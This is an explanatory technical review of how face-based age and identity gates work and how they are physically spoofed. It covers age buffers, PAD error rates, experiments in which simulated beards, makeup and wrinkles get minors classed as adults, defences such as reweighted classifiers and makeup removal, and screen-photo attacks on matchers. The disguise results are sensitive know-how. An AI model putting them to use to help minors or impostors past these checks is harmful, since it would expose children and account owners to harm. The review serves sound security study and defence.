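# Physical spoofing of face-based age and identity checks, and the defences against it

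## How face-based gates decide and how they are physically spoofed

A face-based gate uses a camera and software to decide from a person's face whether to let them in. Adult websites and social media services use these gates to keep out children, and shops use them when selling alcohol. They also replace passcodes on phones and keys on office doors. These gates use two kinds of learned model. An *age estimator* outputs an age from a face image without identifying the person. An *identity matcher* compares a face with one stored at enrolment and accepts the person if the two are similar enough.

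Physical tricks can fool both. A teenager can hold up a photograph of a parent, and a thief can wear a mask of the phone's owner. Anything someone shows the camera to make the system decide wrongly is called a *presentation attack*, or "spoofing" in everyday language. *Presentation attack detection* (PAD) covers every automatic method for recognising such attacks. *Liveness detection* is the part of PAD that tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a good deal for age checks.

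The two models also need different data. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the ongoing test of age estimators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an estimator learns from photographs of people whose ages are known and needs only one picture of the user, which the operator can then delete. A matcher learns from photographs labelled by identity and needs an earlier picture of the user to compare with the new one.

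### One selfie, from camera to decision

When a website requires visitors to be 18 and asks for a selfie, the browser or app captures a frame or a short video. A face detector finds the face and crops the picture around it. Many systems then locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotate and scale the crop so that every face is in the same position. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) aligns faces this way before estimating ages for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, where a human operator uses the result to look for age fraud. A quality check may also reject pictures that are too dark or blurred to use.

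The PAD detector then scores how genuine the presentation looks, and the gate compares the score with a threshold. Some detectors use the same picture as the age estimator, while others need an extra sensor or ask the user to move. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, reports that live providers typically add liveness checks to face detection and age estimation. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST test, likewise notes that a working system usually needs PAD coupled to the estimator.

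If the picture passes these checks, the estimator or matcher produces a number, which the gate compares with a second threshold to decide whether the person passes. On an age gate, a low number usually leads to another check, such as an identity document. To succeed, an attacker needs the detector to find a face, the quality check to accept it, PAD to miss the spoof, and the number to fall on the right side of the threshold, all in the same attempt.

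**How an estimator arrives at an age.** One common design treats age as a classification problem. The winner of a 2015 competition in estimating apparent age, a system called DEX, used 101 age classes, as *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) recounts. For each age $k$ the network outputs a probability $p_k$, and the estimate is the expected value, the average of all the ages weighted by their probabilities:

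$$\hat{y} = \sum_k k \, p_k$$

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, apply the same conversion to the classifiers they test. The gate passes a user if $\hat{y} \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the required age. In a hypothetical case, if the network puts 50% on age 16, 30% on 18 and 20% on 24, the expected age is 8 + 5.4 + 4.8 = 18.2. The user passes a threshold of 18 even though 16 is the most probable age. Moving ten percentage points from 16 to 24 raises the estimate to 19. An attacker therefore doesn't need to make an adult age the most probable one, and shifting a little probability to the older classes may be enough.

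Estimators also err towards the mean, overestimating the age of young people and underestimating that of old ones, as Christopher Gaul of the vendor Cognitec explained at a European Association for Biometrics workshop in March 2026. Poor image quality strengthens this bias, according to *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, an account of the workshop in the trade publication Biometric Update. Because the bias favours minors at an age gate, the image quality check is part of the gate's security.

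Some vendors train a model to answer yes or no to "over 18?" instead of estimating an age. Gaul reported that Cognitec's yes/no model wrongly flagged fewer people as under age than its age estimator did, but Hanaoka and colleagues found no advantage for dedicated yes/no functions in any of the algorithms they compared. Gaul's comparison covers one vendor and one kind of error, so the wider test by Hanaoka and colleagues probably deserves more weight.

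**How a matcher compares two faces.** A matcher turns each face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (512 is a common length) that a neural network computes so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. The system scales each list to length one, so that only its direction counts, and measures the angle $\theta$ between the stored embedding $a$ and the new one $b$:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \cos\theta$$

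The similarity $s$ is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) uses this method, computing both embeddings with one model and comparing the angle between them to a preset threshold. With a similarity threshold of 0.5 (60 degrees), a pair of faces whose embeddings are 40 degrees apart (similarity 0.77) would pass, and a pair 75 degrees apart (0.26) would fail.

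The network has to be trained to produce embeddings that distinguish people, and a standard method comes from *ArcFace* (2018). During training the network classifies pictures by person, and for each picture the method adds a fixed margin to the angle between its embedding and the direction that represents the right person. The margin makes the task harder, so the network has to place one person's embeddings closer together and different people's further apart. Engineers then discard the classifier and keep the part that computes embeddings, a step that *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) describes clearly while applying the method to heartbeat signals. Embeddings trained this way let a phone recognise an owner who was never in the training data.

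### The age buffer

Age estimates are off by a year or more on average, so most operators add an *age buffer*. The gate passes only people whose estimated age reaches a threshold above the legal age, and sends everyone else to another check. Hanaoka and colleagues give 25 as the common threshold for a legal age of 18. A legal age of 21 needs a higher threshold for the same protection.

NIST measures the accuracy of age estimates mainly by *mean absolute error*, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. In the results of 6 November 2026, the best algorithm for ages 13 to 17, from the Slovak firm Innovatrics, had an error of 1.45 years. Idemia's followed at 1.47 and Rigrai's at 1.59, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* (2026). These figures come from visa photographs taken in Mexico.

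The share of people of each true age who get through a gate is a better guide than the average error. An average error of a year and a half is small compared with a seven-year buffer, but it doesn't show the occasional large overestimates, which matter most for a gate. It also counts a 17-year-old judged to be 14 the same as one judged to be 20. The table gives the share who get through at each age for two algorithms from the August 2025 update of the NIST test, measured on photographs from US immigration offices and averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

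| True age | Regula-000, required age 25 | Regula-000, required age 28 | Yoti-003, required age 25 | Yoti-003, required age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 24.2% | 7.3% |

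The bottom row shows that widening the buffer by raising the required age from 25 to 28 cuts a 20-year-old's chance of passing with Regula's algorithm from 12.0% to 3.1%. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* gives similar drops for two newer algorithms, from 14.0% to 3.6% for ROC-002 and from 16.4% to 3.7% for Yoti-004. If the legal age is 21, such a pass is a false positive, because it lets an under-age person through. If the legal age is 18, the 20-year-old is entitled to enter, and Regula's algorithm wrongly turns away 88% of people that age when the required age is 25.

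The buffer sends more adults to a further check. Giving every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, Hanaoka and colleagues calculate that Regula's algorithm would send 12.6% of adults to a further check at a required age of 25, and 19.0% at 28. Nearly all of them would be in their late teens or twenties.

Protection also varies with sex and place of birth. With the same algorithm and a required age of 25, about 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa pass, but none of the 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe do. One of the weaker algorithms in the test passes 46% of those women and 3% of those men. The type of photo also affects the results. On airport photos, where lighting and head angle vary, the best algorithm in November 2026 passed 0.2% of under-age men and 0.3% of under-age women at a required age of 25, while one new submission passed 13.8% of the women. Biometric Update found that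 only one of 61 algorithms, Idemia's latest, kept under-age passes below 1% for both sexes, on every type of photo and for legal ages of both 18 and 21.

Age estimates vary even when the face barely changes. NIST ran its algorithms on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina has taken of himself every day since 2000, with the same pose and almost the same framing. Most algorithms' estimates changed by a year or more from one day to the next, and all the algorithms tended to overestimate his age. When a gate allows several tries, this variation makes a pass on at least one of them more likely.

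All of these errors involve people who were not trying to deceive anyone. They were applying for visas, crossing borders or standing in police stations, and had no reason to look older for an age check. Hanaoka and colleagues say that they do not measure disguises, cosmetics or other presentation attacks. One of their summary measures does allow for motive, by assuming that 60% of 17-year-olds but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try to get through a gate for adults. They call this model ad hoc, and it still assumes that the teenagers do not alter their faces. The NIST figures are best read as a lower bound on the error rate of a gate under attack, and they give little indication of how much higher the rate would be in a real attack.

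### Artefacts, disguises and stand-ins

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) define presentation attacks broadly enough to include both objects and human features. An *artefact attack* puts an object, such as a paper print, a phone or tablet screen, or a mask, in place of a live face. In a *disguise attack*, the person at the camera changes the appearance of their own face, for instance with makeup or drawn-on facial hair. A *stand-in* is a real, eligible person who completes the check for someone else without faking anything. For example, an older brother might take the selfie and hand back the phone.

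A stand-in who is old enough can pass an age check on someone else's behalf. The stand-in's face is live and unaltered, so PAD and the age estimator can both work correctly and the wrong person still gets in. No analysis of the image can show who will use the account afterwards, so the defence has to come from other measures, such as repeating the check later. Identity matching is less exposed because the stand-in would have to be the enrolled person, though an employee can still open the door for a friend.

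*Camera injection* falls outside physical spoofing because the attacker replaces the camera's data stream with other footage, and nothing physical appears in front of the lens. The same fake video is an artefact attack when it plays on a screen held up to the camera and an injection when software feeds it straight into the app. The ISO/IEC PAD standard covers only attacks at the capture device during presentation, so it excludes injection. Injection also requires different defences, because the gate has to establish where the data came from, regardless of what the footage shows.

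An age gate is in one respect easier to spoof than an identity check, because any adult-looking face will do. To fool an identity matcher, an attacker has to imitate a particular person closely enough for the embedding to fall within a narrow angle of the stored one. In NIST's figures, Regula's age-estimation algorithm turns away 12.6% of adults at a required age of 25 and passes the other 87% or so. A photograph of almost any middle-aged person would satisfy the estimator, which leaves PAD as the only real obstacle.

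Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory, pointed out at the March 2026 workshop that someone who puts on makeup to look older is carrying out a spoofing attack while presenting a live face. A liveness test checks whether a living person is there, so it correctly passes a made-up teenager and the attack goes through. Improving liveness detection doesn't help, because a better test accepts the teenager more reliably. Allgrove added that procedures such as botox injections complicate testing further. It is hard to say when a changed appearance becomes an attack.

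A disguise has to overcome both the age estimator and the buffer. A 16-year-old whose age the model estimates correctly without a disguise has to gain nine years to reach 25, but only two to reach 18. Whether makeup can add that much depends on which features the model has learned to use. Sarridis and colleagues explain the danger in terms of *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but that a person can change without changing the true label. Facial hair is a good example because it comes with adulthood and so helps a model predict age, but a child can draw it on with a pen.

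The buffer therefore allows for errors in estimating the age of undisguised people, and it means a disguised person has to look even older to pass, but it gives no protection against a photograph of a 50-year-old.

### Counting the errors of a spoof detector

A PAD system makes two kinds of mistake, and the standard measures keep them apart. Testers first group attacks into *species*, classes of attack objects made in the same way, such as paper prints or silicone masks. ISO/IEC then define three rates:

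- **APCER** is the share of attacks of one species that the PAD wrongly classes as genuine.
- **BPCER** is the share of genuine presentations that the PAD wrongly classes as attacks.
- **IAPAR** is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the whole system accepts, after both PAD and matching.

In an invented test of a phone's face unlock, the PAD lets through 2 of 100 paper prints and 30 of 100 silicone masks, and wrongly stops 20 of 1,000 genuine presentations. APCER is then 2% for prints and 30% for masks, and BPCER is 2%. The 30 masks that get past the PAD must still match the owner's face. If 21 of them do, IAPAR for masks is 21%.

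The tester can now move the PAD threshold without changing the detector. A stricter threshold demands a more genuine-looking presentation, and every rate shifts:

| PAD threshold | APCER, prints | APCER, masks | IAPAR, masks | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 2% | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Strict | 0% | 12% | 8% | 8% |

Moving the threshold from lenient to strict cuts the share of masks that unlock the phone from 39% to 8%, but it locks out sixteen times as many honest users. A gate could reach an APCER of zero by refusing everybody, so an APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold. On a website that checks a million honest visitors a day, raising the BPCER from 2% to 8% would wrongly refuse 60,000 more of them each day. Only a detector that better separates fakes from real faces can lower both rates at once.

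Averaging over species is also risky. At the middle threshold the PAD misses 32 of the 200 attacks, or 16%, but that is not the miss rate for either prints or masks. ISO/IEC give an example with ten species. One system catches every attack from nine of them and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another catches 85% of each. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get past it every time.

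In PAD testing, a "false positive" is a genuine user flagged as an attacker, but in NIST's age tests it is a minor let in. IAPAR requires an enrolled person to impersonate, which an age gate does not have. The equivalent for an age gate is the share of attacks of one species that pass both PAD and age estimation. For photographs of middle-aged adults, this share will be close to APCER because the estimator stops so few of them. In the phone example, by contrast, the matcher caught nearly a third of the masks that the PAD had missed.

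Testers can also include disguises in this scheme. ISO/IEC count a specific alteration to several people's fingerprints as a species, and by the same logic, one style of drawn-on moustache worn by many volunteers would also be a species. A PAD that consists only of a liveness test should have an APCER near 100% for this species, but a test limited to prints, screens and masks would not measure it.

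## Experiments on age estimators with makeup, facial hair and ageing effects

*Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, 2014) gave early evidence that makeup shifts automated age estimates, even when the wearer is not trying to deceive a machine. The study ran an open-source age estimator on before-and-after photographs of 151 young women from online makeup tutorials. Estimates differed between two photographs of the same woman without makeup, and differed more when she wore makeup in one of them. A second set showed 53 people who appeared to be over 30 and had put on makeup partly to look younger. The estimates were lower after makeup for 57% of them, and lower by at least five years for 32%.

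### Simulated disguises at a threshold of 18

Twelve years later, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, tested whether similar changes could get a minor through an age gate. To avoid putting cosmetics on children, they used an AI image editor to add a beard, grey hair, mature makeup or wrinkles to 329 photographs from public research datasets. The photographs showed people aged 10 to 21, of whom 168 were under 18. The researchers tested five specialised vision models, including DEX, and three general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI, which they asked how old the person looked.

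The main result is a *flip rate*, the share of people the model first classed as under age but classed as old enough after their appearance was changed. The table gives flip rates at a threshold of 18, and its last row gives the average change in estimated age.

| Model | Beard | Grey hair | Makeup | Wrinkles | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 52% | 13% | 35% | 31% | 73% |
| Custom-Best | 59% | 26% | 45% | 34% | 75% |
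| Herosan | 47% | 24% | 49% | 19% | 67% |
| MiViaLab | 56% | 20% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| DEX | 69% | 16% | 35% | 23% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 22% | 32% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 33% | 37% | 32% | 71% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 37% | 29% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Average | 47% | 23% | 37% | 27% | 69% |
| Average shift, years | +3.6 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +7.7 |

A beard alone led the models to judge as adults between 28% and 69% of the people they had first judged to be minors. It worked better on the specialised models (57% on average) than on the general-purpose ones (31%). Grey hair had more effect on the general-purpose models, adding about four years to their estimates and less than one year to the specialised models'. The two kinds of model apparently rely on different signs of age. The effects are also roughly additive, since the four separate shifts sum to 7.2 years, close to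 the 7.7-year shift from the combination.

Teenagers aged 15 to 17 were the easiest to pass off as adults because their estimated ages were already close to 18. A single change seldom raised a 10- to 12-year-old's estimate to 18 or above, although all four together often did so for 13- and 14-year-olds.

The combined result covers only the 286 of 329 photographs that had usable versions of all four changes. The image editor refused some requests, mostly for minors, and 81% of the 43 excluded photographs showed minors. Shen and colleagues think the true flip rate could therefore be higher. It could also be lower, because the editor may have refused the most childlike faces, which are the hardest to make an estimator classify as 18 or older.

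### What the flip rate counts

Shen and colleagues calculate the attack success rate over everyone whom a model first judged to be under 18, including some people who were really 18 to 21. When a beard moves a 19-year-old's estimate from 17 to 20, it has corrected the model's mistake, but the change is counted as a successful attack. Suppose a model classes 100 people as minors, and 20 of them are really young adults. If a beard changes the result to adult for 32 of the 80 minors and 15 of the 20 young adults, the reported rate is 47%, while the rate for minors is 40%. A beard probably changes the result more often for young adults, since few of them look much younger than 18.

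The flip rate also leaves out minors whom a model judged to be 18 or over without any disguise. Custom-Best, the most accurate of the eight models on unaltered photographs, judged 108 people to be under 18, although the set contained 168 minors. At least 60 minors (36%) therefore passed undisguised. With DEX, at least 111 of the 168 did. Because it omits these minors, the flip rate understates how many minors in a disguised group would pass an age check set at exactly 18.

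Makeup flipped 37% of the people judged to be minors to adults but left the average estimate unchanged, so other estimates must have fallen by about as much as these rose. Shen and colleagues infer that makeup selectively raises the estimates of people already near the threshold, but random variation would produce much the same pattern. If an edit added random errors to the estimates, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years, it would lift more than a third of the faces first estimated at 17 over the threshold, along with a quarter of those at 16 and about a sixth of those at 15. It would lower other estimates just as often, but a flip rate counts only upward crossings.

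To separate the two explanations, the researchers could put the same faces through the same editor with a change unrelated to age, such as a new background, and count the flips. Chen and colleagues used a similar control in 2014, when they compared two photographs of the same woman without makeup. Shen and colleagues did not include such a control or measure how much the editor's output varies between runs.

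The grey-hair edit, which was supposed to leave the face unchanged, gives a rough idea of how large the noise could be. It flipped only 13% of MiVOLO's under-age estimates. If every edit adds a similar amount of noise, noise explains at most 13 of the 35 percentage points for makeup on this model. The rest may come from repainting the skin, which seems to move estimates unpredictably in both directions. The beard result is much firmer, because a beard raised the average estimate of all eight models by 1.6 to 5.1 years, which noise that averages zero cannot do.

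### Drawn-on changes at a threshold of 13

Sarridis and colleagues used cruder disguises and younger children. Their software drew stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick onto photographs as flat shapes that resemble marker pen or basic cosmetics. They set the threshold at 13, the minimum age on many social media services, and took the test faces from three public datasets. Most of the children were between 3 and 12. The researchers counted a flip only when a model had first correctly classed a child as under 13, which avoids the problem with young adults.

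They also repeated the test with photorealistic versions of the four changes. The table averages results over seven models and three datasets. The net loss is the fall in the share of children correctly classed as under 13, so children newly classed as under 13 offset those who no longer are.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn | Net loss, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic | Net loss, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
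| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 16.8 points | 36.3% | 30.8 points |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 7.2 points | 8.8% | 6.0 points |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 1.1 points | 9.8% | 6.0 points |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 0.1 points | 15.7% | 12.1 points |

The drawn moustache flipped 2.5% of the children from correctly failing to wrongly passing, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so almost as many flipped the other way. A flip rate of 2% or 3% in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Stubble had a far higher flip rate and added 2.9 years to the average estimate. The photorealistic beard added 6.5 years. A realistic moustache had a clear effect, compared with almost none for the drawn one. Lipstick was the exception to this difference between drawn and realistic versions, perhaps because a flat red shape already looks much like lipstick.

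These averages combine very different results from individual models. For MiVOLO, drawn stubble flipped 61% of the children on two of the datasets and 43% on the third. For LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model that can discuss images, it flipped between 0.2% and 7.3%. SigLIP2, a vision-language model adapted to classify ages, was most sensitive to lipstick, which flipped 40% of the children on one dataset. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not guarantee robustness. LLaVA-1.6 and a classifier called ViT-Age had almost the same average error, 3.2 and 3.3 years, but stubble flipped up to 37% of the children for ViT-Age.

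Even a single model's results depend on the photographs used to test it. Stubble caused the FairFace model to misclassify 7.6% of children in the FairFace dataset, whose training images it had learned from, and 30.3% in another dataset. An operator who tests an estimator only on pictures resembling its training data could therefore miss most of these errors.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared demographic groups, using FairFace photographs of children aged 3 to 9. Drawn stubble flipped the result for 24.0% of Indian children and 23.7% of Black children, compared with 17.7% of White and 13.9% of East Asian children. Every change flipped results more often for girls than for boys, but the gap varied widely. Eye makeup flipped the result for 4.8% of girls and 2.4% of boys, while a moustache did so for 2.0% of girls and 1.9% of boys. They report no margins of error for the group results, so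 the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

Both studies used research models and general-purpose AI models, but no commercial age-check products. They fed edited files directly to the estimator, without a camera or PAD in between.

### Facial hair as a shortcut and a sign of age

A textbook shortcut is a feature with no real connection to what a model should recognise. Sarridis and colleagues describe a gender classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. The classifier learns to treat blond hair as a sign that someone is female. Its developers can fix this by adding pictures of blond men, without discarding useful evidence, because hair colour doesn't indicate gender.

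Facial hair is harder to deal with because it is real evidence of age. An estimator that relies heavily on beards can be fooled by a drawn-on one, but ignoring them would make it less accurate on people who are not trying to deceive it. Grey hair and wrinkles pose the same problem. The developer has to train the model to discount a beard when the rest of the face looks like a child's. This requires examples of childlike faces with beards, which ordinary photo collections almost entirely lack.

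*Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (Anda, Becker and colleagues, 2020) found accidental errors of this kind in real photographs. It tested two commercial services, from Microsoft and Amazon, on more than 21,800 pictures of minors. When Microsoft's estimate was off by more than five years, the error often grew with the amount of facial hair the service detected, even among children aged five and six. The detected hair was actually fake moustaches and beards, or food around the mouth. Amazon's service showed no such relationship, although its average error was twice as large.

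The correlations are only suggestive. At age one, beard, moustache, sideburns, underexposure and image noise all have the same correlation with the error (0.81), so one or two unusual photographs may account for all of them. Still, some of these children were photographed wearing real props, which was not done in either of the 2026 attack studies.

### Evidence from cosmetics on real faces

Most experiments with real makeup measure human judgement. agediscrimination.info's *how makeup affects the perception of age* summarises one in which 44 young women made themselves up as if for a night out, and the average guess at their age rose from 22.3 to 23.5. Scientific American's *Makeup Makes Older Faces Look Younger, and Younger Faces Look Older* reports that professional makeup also made women of about 20 look older, but made middle-aged women look younger.

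Clapés, Bilici and colleagues (2018), in *From apparent to real age*, found a similar crossover in 7,591 photographs with about 38 age guesses each. People wearing makeup looked older than they were if they were under 24, and younger if they were over 27. The study compared different people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of makeup. Observers also overestimated the age of girls and women between 13 and 18, many of whom wore no makeup, by about five years on average.

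The 1.2-year rise was in human observers' estimates, and it is small compared with the shifts from simulated beards. The evidence from automated estimators is weaker. Chen and colleagues reported how much makeup changed the estimated ages of the young women they tested, but not whether the estimates rose or fell, so their result doesn't show that makeup made anyone look older. Shen and colleagues cite the study as finding makeup-related errors of up to 5.84 years, but that number is the estimator's average error on 10,000 ordinary photographs separate from the makeup test.

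Another part of the 2014 study comes closer to a physical test of facial hair. It used photographs of 32 women who had made themselves up as men, including with painted moustaches and beards. A commercial gender classifier identified every photograph as female before the makeup and only 39% afterwards. Physical makeup can evidently mislead a gender classifier working from photographs, at least one of that period.

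Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) describe trying lipstick and fake beards at age checks, but these anecdotes don't show how often the disguises work. A controlled test would involve photographing the same teenagers with and without disguises and running current estimators on both sets. Sarridis and colleagues list a systematic evaluation on physically altered faces as future work. Adults aged 18 to 20 could take part in such a test, which reduces the ethical difficulty, and a gate that requires an estimated age of 25 should stop most of them too.

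### What an age buffer does against these shifts

Shen and colleagues tested a threshold of 18, and Sarridis and colleagues a threshold of 13. Neither study tested a buffer, although most operators use one. Adding the average shift from all four of Shen and colleagues' changes to a few starting estimates gives a first idea of the effect:

| Estimate without disguise | Estimate with a shift of 7.7 years | Required age 18 | Required age 25 |
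|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 18.7 | Passes | Further check |
| 14 | 21.7 | Passes | Further check |
| 17 | 24.7 | Passes | Further check |
| 18 | 25.7 | Passes | Passes |

With no buffer, anyone whose undisguised face the model would estimate to be 10.3 or older can pass with the disguise. With a required age of 25, that minimum rises to 17.3. The seven-year buffer almost cancels the average shift, so the gate performs about as well against disguised teenagers as a gate with no buffer does against undisguised ones. That is still poor performance, because the models in this study passed many minors who wore no disguise.

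Individual shifts also vary widely around the average. Shen and colleagues illustrate their paper with four children aged 11, 12, 14 and 15. With all four changes, MiVOLO estimated their ages as 25, 36, 23 and 20. All four would pass at a threshold of 18, and the two youngest would also pass at 25. These examples don't show how often this happens. If the shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 7.7 years and a standard deviation of five, a 16-year-old whose age the model normally estimates correctly would pass 87% of the time at a threshold of 18 and 40% of the time at 25.

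The size of the effect also depends on the estimator. The four changes added 5.9 years on average for two of the eight models and 11.8 for another, Herosan. An increase of 11.8 years would raise Herosan's estimate for a child from 13.2 to 25. If makeup alone shifts machine estimates by about the 1.2 years measured with human observers, it is a much smaller threat to a buffered gate.

A gate with a legal age of 13 has less room for a buffer. Requiring an estimated age of 20 would send nearly every eligible teenager to a further check, so the gate depends more on how well the estimator resists disguise.

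### Retraining a small classifier

Sarridis and colleagues tested a way to make an estimator more resistant without retraining it. They used each of the seven models, unchanged, to turn a face into *features*, the numbers that the network computes before its final decision. They then trained a small two-layer classifier on these features to decide whether a face was under age or old enough. The training data included some under-age faces with the drawn-on changes. In the hardest version, these made up only 1% of the under-age examples.

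Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is on each example. With so few disguised faces, the classifier can get all of them wrong and still have a low average. A method called BPA changes the weights. It first groups the training examples into clusters with similar features, without anyone having to label which faces carry a disguise. It then gives more weight to small clusters on which the classifier does badly. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $w_{c(i)}$ is the weight of its cluster, the two methods minimise:

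$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \qquad\qquad \text{BPA: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{c(i)}\,\ell_i$$

For example, if 10 of 1,000 under-age faces are disguised, misclassifying all 10 raises the unweighted error rate by one percentage point. If those 10 form a cluster with a weight of 30, misclassifying them counts as much as misclassifying 300 undisguised faces, so the classifier has to rely on features that still indicate the child's age.

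With 1% disguised examples, BPA beat ordinary training on all seven models. The table gives the share of children that each model correctly classed as underage in whichever of the four disguises worked best against it.

| Features from | Ordinary training | BPA |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| MiVOLO | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| ViT-Age | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 78.0% | 89.2% |
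| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 89.2% | 95.4% |

Before retraining, stubble flipped MiVOLO's classification of 61% of these children. This fell to about 34% with ordinary training and 3.7% with BPA. The frozen features evidently still held enough information to recognise a child behind the stubble, but the original model used it poorly. The advantage of reweighting shrank as disguised examples became more common. At 10%, ordinary training slightly outperformed BPA for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, so a developer who can produce plenty of disguised examples may not need BPA.

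These results don't show how often the classifier would wrongly reject adults, because the test set contained only under-age faces. A classifier that rejected everybody would have scored 100%. In the training set, only the under-age faces received the drawn-on changes, so a classifier could learn that a drawn moustache or bright lipstick is itself a sign of being under age. That would stop these disguises, but it might also turn away an adult who wears lipstick. The test used the same four drawings as the training, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would resist a photorealistic beard, a costume beard or an attack adapted to the new classifier.

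### Removing makeup before estimating age

Another defence removes makeup from the selfie before passing it to an unmodified age estimator. *DiffClean* (Gavas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *diffusion model*, a network that makes pictures by removing noise in small steps. It adds noise to the selfie and then removes it, steering the result towards the same face without makeup. The whole process takes about two seconds.

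Gavas and colleagues trained their model to remove makeup, using photographs to which they had added artificial makeup so that they had each face with and without it. They penalised the model for four kinds of mistake. The first penalty uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as embeddings in a common space. It compares the direction from the phrase "face with makeup" to "face without makeup" in that space with the direction from the picture with makeup to the model's cleaned version. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is smallest when they agree.

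The second penalty keeps the person recognisable, and the third discourages unnecessary changes to the picture. The fourth applies when the estimated age of the cleaned face differs from the person's labelled age. With the makeup penalty alone, the average age error on validation images was 9.28 years. Adding the identity and picture penalties reduced it to 4.70, and then adding the age penalty reduced it to 4.42. Most of the improvement therefore came from stopping the filter from damaging the face.

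The main test used 2,556 photographs with artificial makeup and a different age estimator, MiVOLO. Filtering out the makeup raised the share of people correctly classed as minors or adults from 82.8% to 88.6% and cut the average age error from 6.56 to 5.71 years. The 2026 supplement to *DIFFCLEAN* reports a much smaller gain on a second dataset, from 93.7% to 94.6%, with no change in the average error. Estimates on that dataset were already accurate with makeup on, so the filter had less error to correct.

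With the filter, the share of 10- to 14-year-olds placed in the right age group rose from 26.5% to 46.2%, and that of 15- to 19-year-olds from 28.8% to 43.0%. Among people in their twenties, it fell from 75.6% to 65.0%, and the number of underestimates roughly doubled. The filter seems to undo the effect of makeup but also to make young adults look younger in general. This is the safer error at an age gate, but it would send more adults to a further check.

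Cleaning also helped two identity matchers recognise the person, though one improved only slightly. However, a filter may leave makeup or artefacts behind, and *AIFR* (2026), a paper on recognising made-up and cartoon-style portraits, warns that these can distort identity cues.

Gavas and colleagues also tried the filter on more than 3,700 photographs of people wearing real makeup. The filter lowered the average estimated age by one to two years, depending on the dataset. The true ages are unknown, so this change could be a correction or a new error. Heavy Halloween-style makeup remained partly visible after filtering. The filter was trained on lip, eye and skin makeup, and the researchers did not test it on false or drawn-on beards, which had the largest effect of any disguise in both attack studies.

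## Experiments on identity matchers with photographs, masks, makeup and printed patterns

The simplest way for an attacker to pass as the enrolled person is to show the camera a photograph of them. An identity matcher without presentation attack detection (PAD) nearly always accepts such a photograph.

### Photographs and screens

Training pulls each person's embeddings together, so the network learns to ignore differences in camera, lighting and angle. Printing a photograph and filming the print changes its colours, contrast and sharpness, much as a worse camera or a dim room would, and the embedding hardly changes. The training labels identify the person in each picture but not whether that person was physically present, so the embedding need not contain any information about whether the face is a print.

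*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), a study of an attack that uses reflected faces, also tested whether five open-source matchers could recognise people from photographs shown on a laptop screen. Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed photographs of 100 people instead of recruiting volunteers. They set each matcher's threshold by its *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1%, ArcFace, AdaFace and buffalo_l recognised everyone, while VGG-Face rejected 3.7% and MagFace 14.8%.

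Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat these rejections as errors on genuine users, but every accepted picture was also a successful screen attack. The sample may have been small, since 3.7% and 14.8% match 1 in 27 and 4 in 27. The test also seems to have compared each photograph shown on a screen with that same photograph, which is easier to match than one taken on another day.

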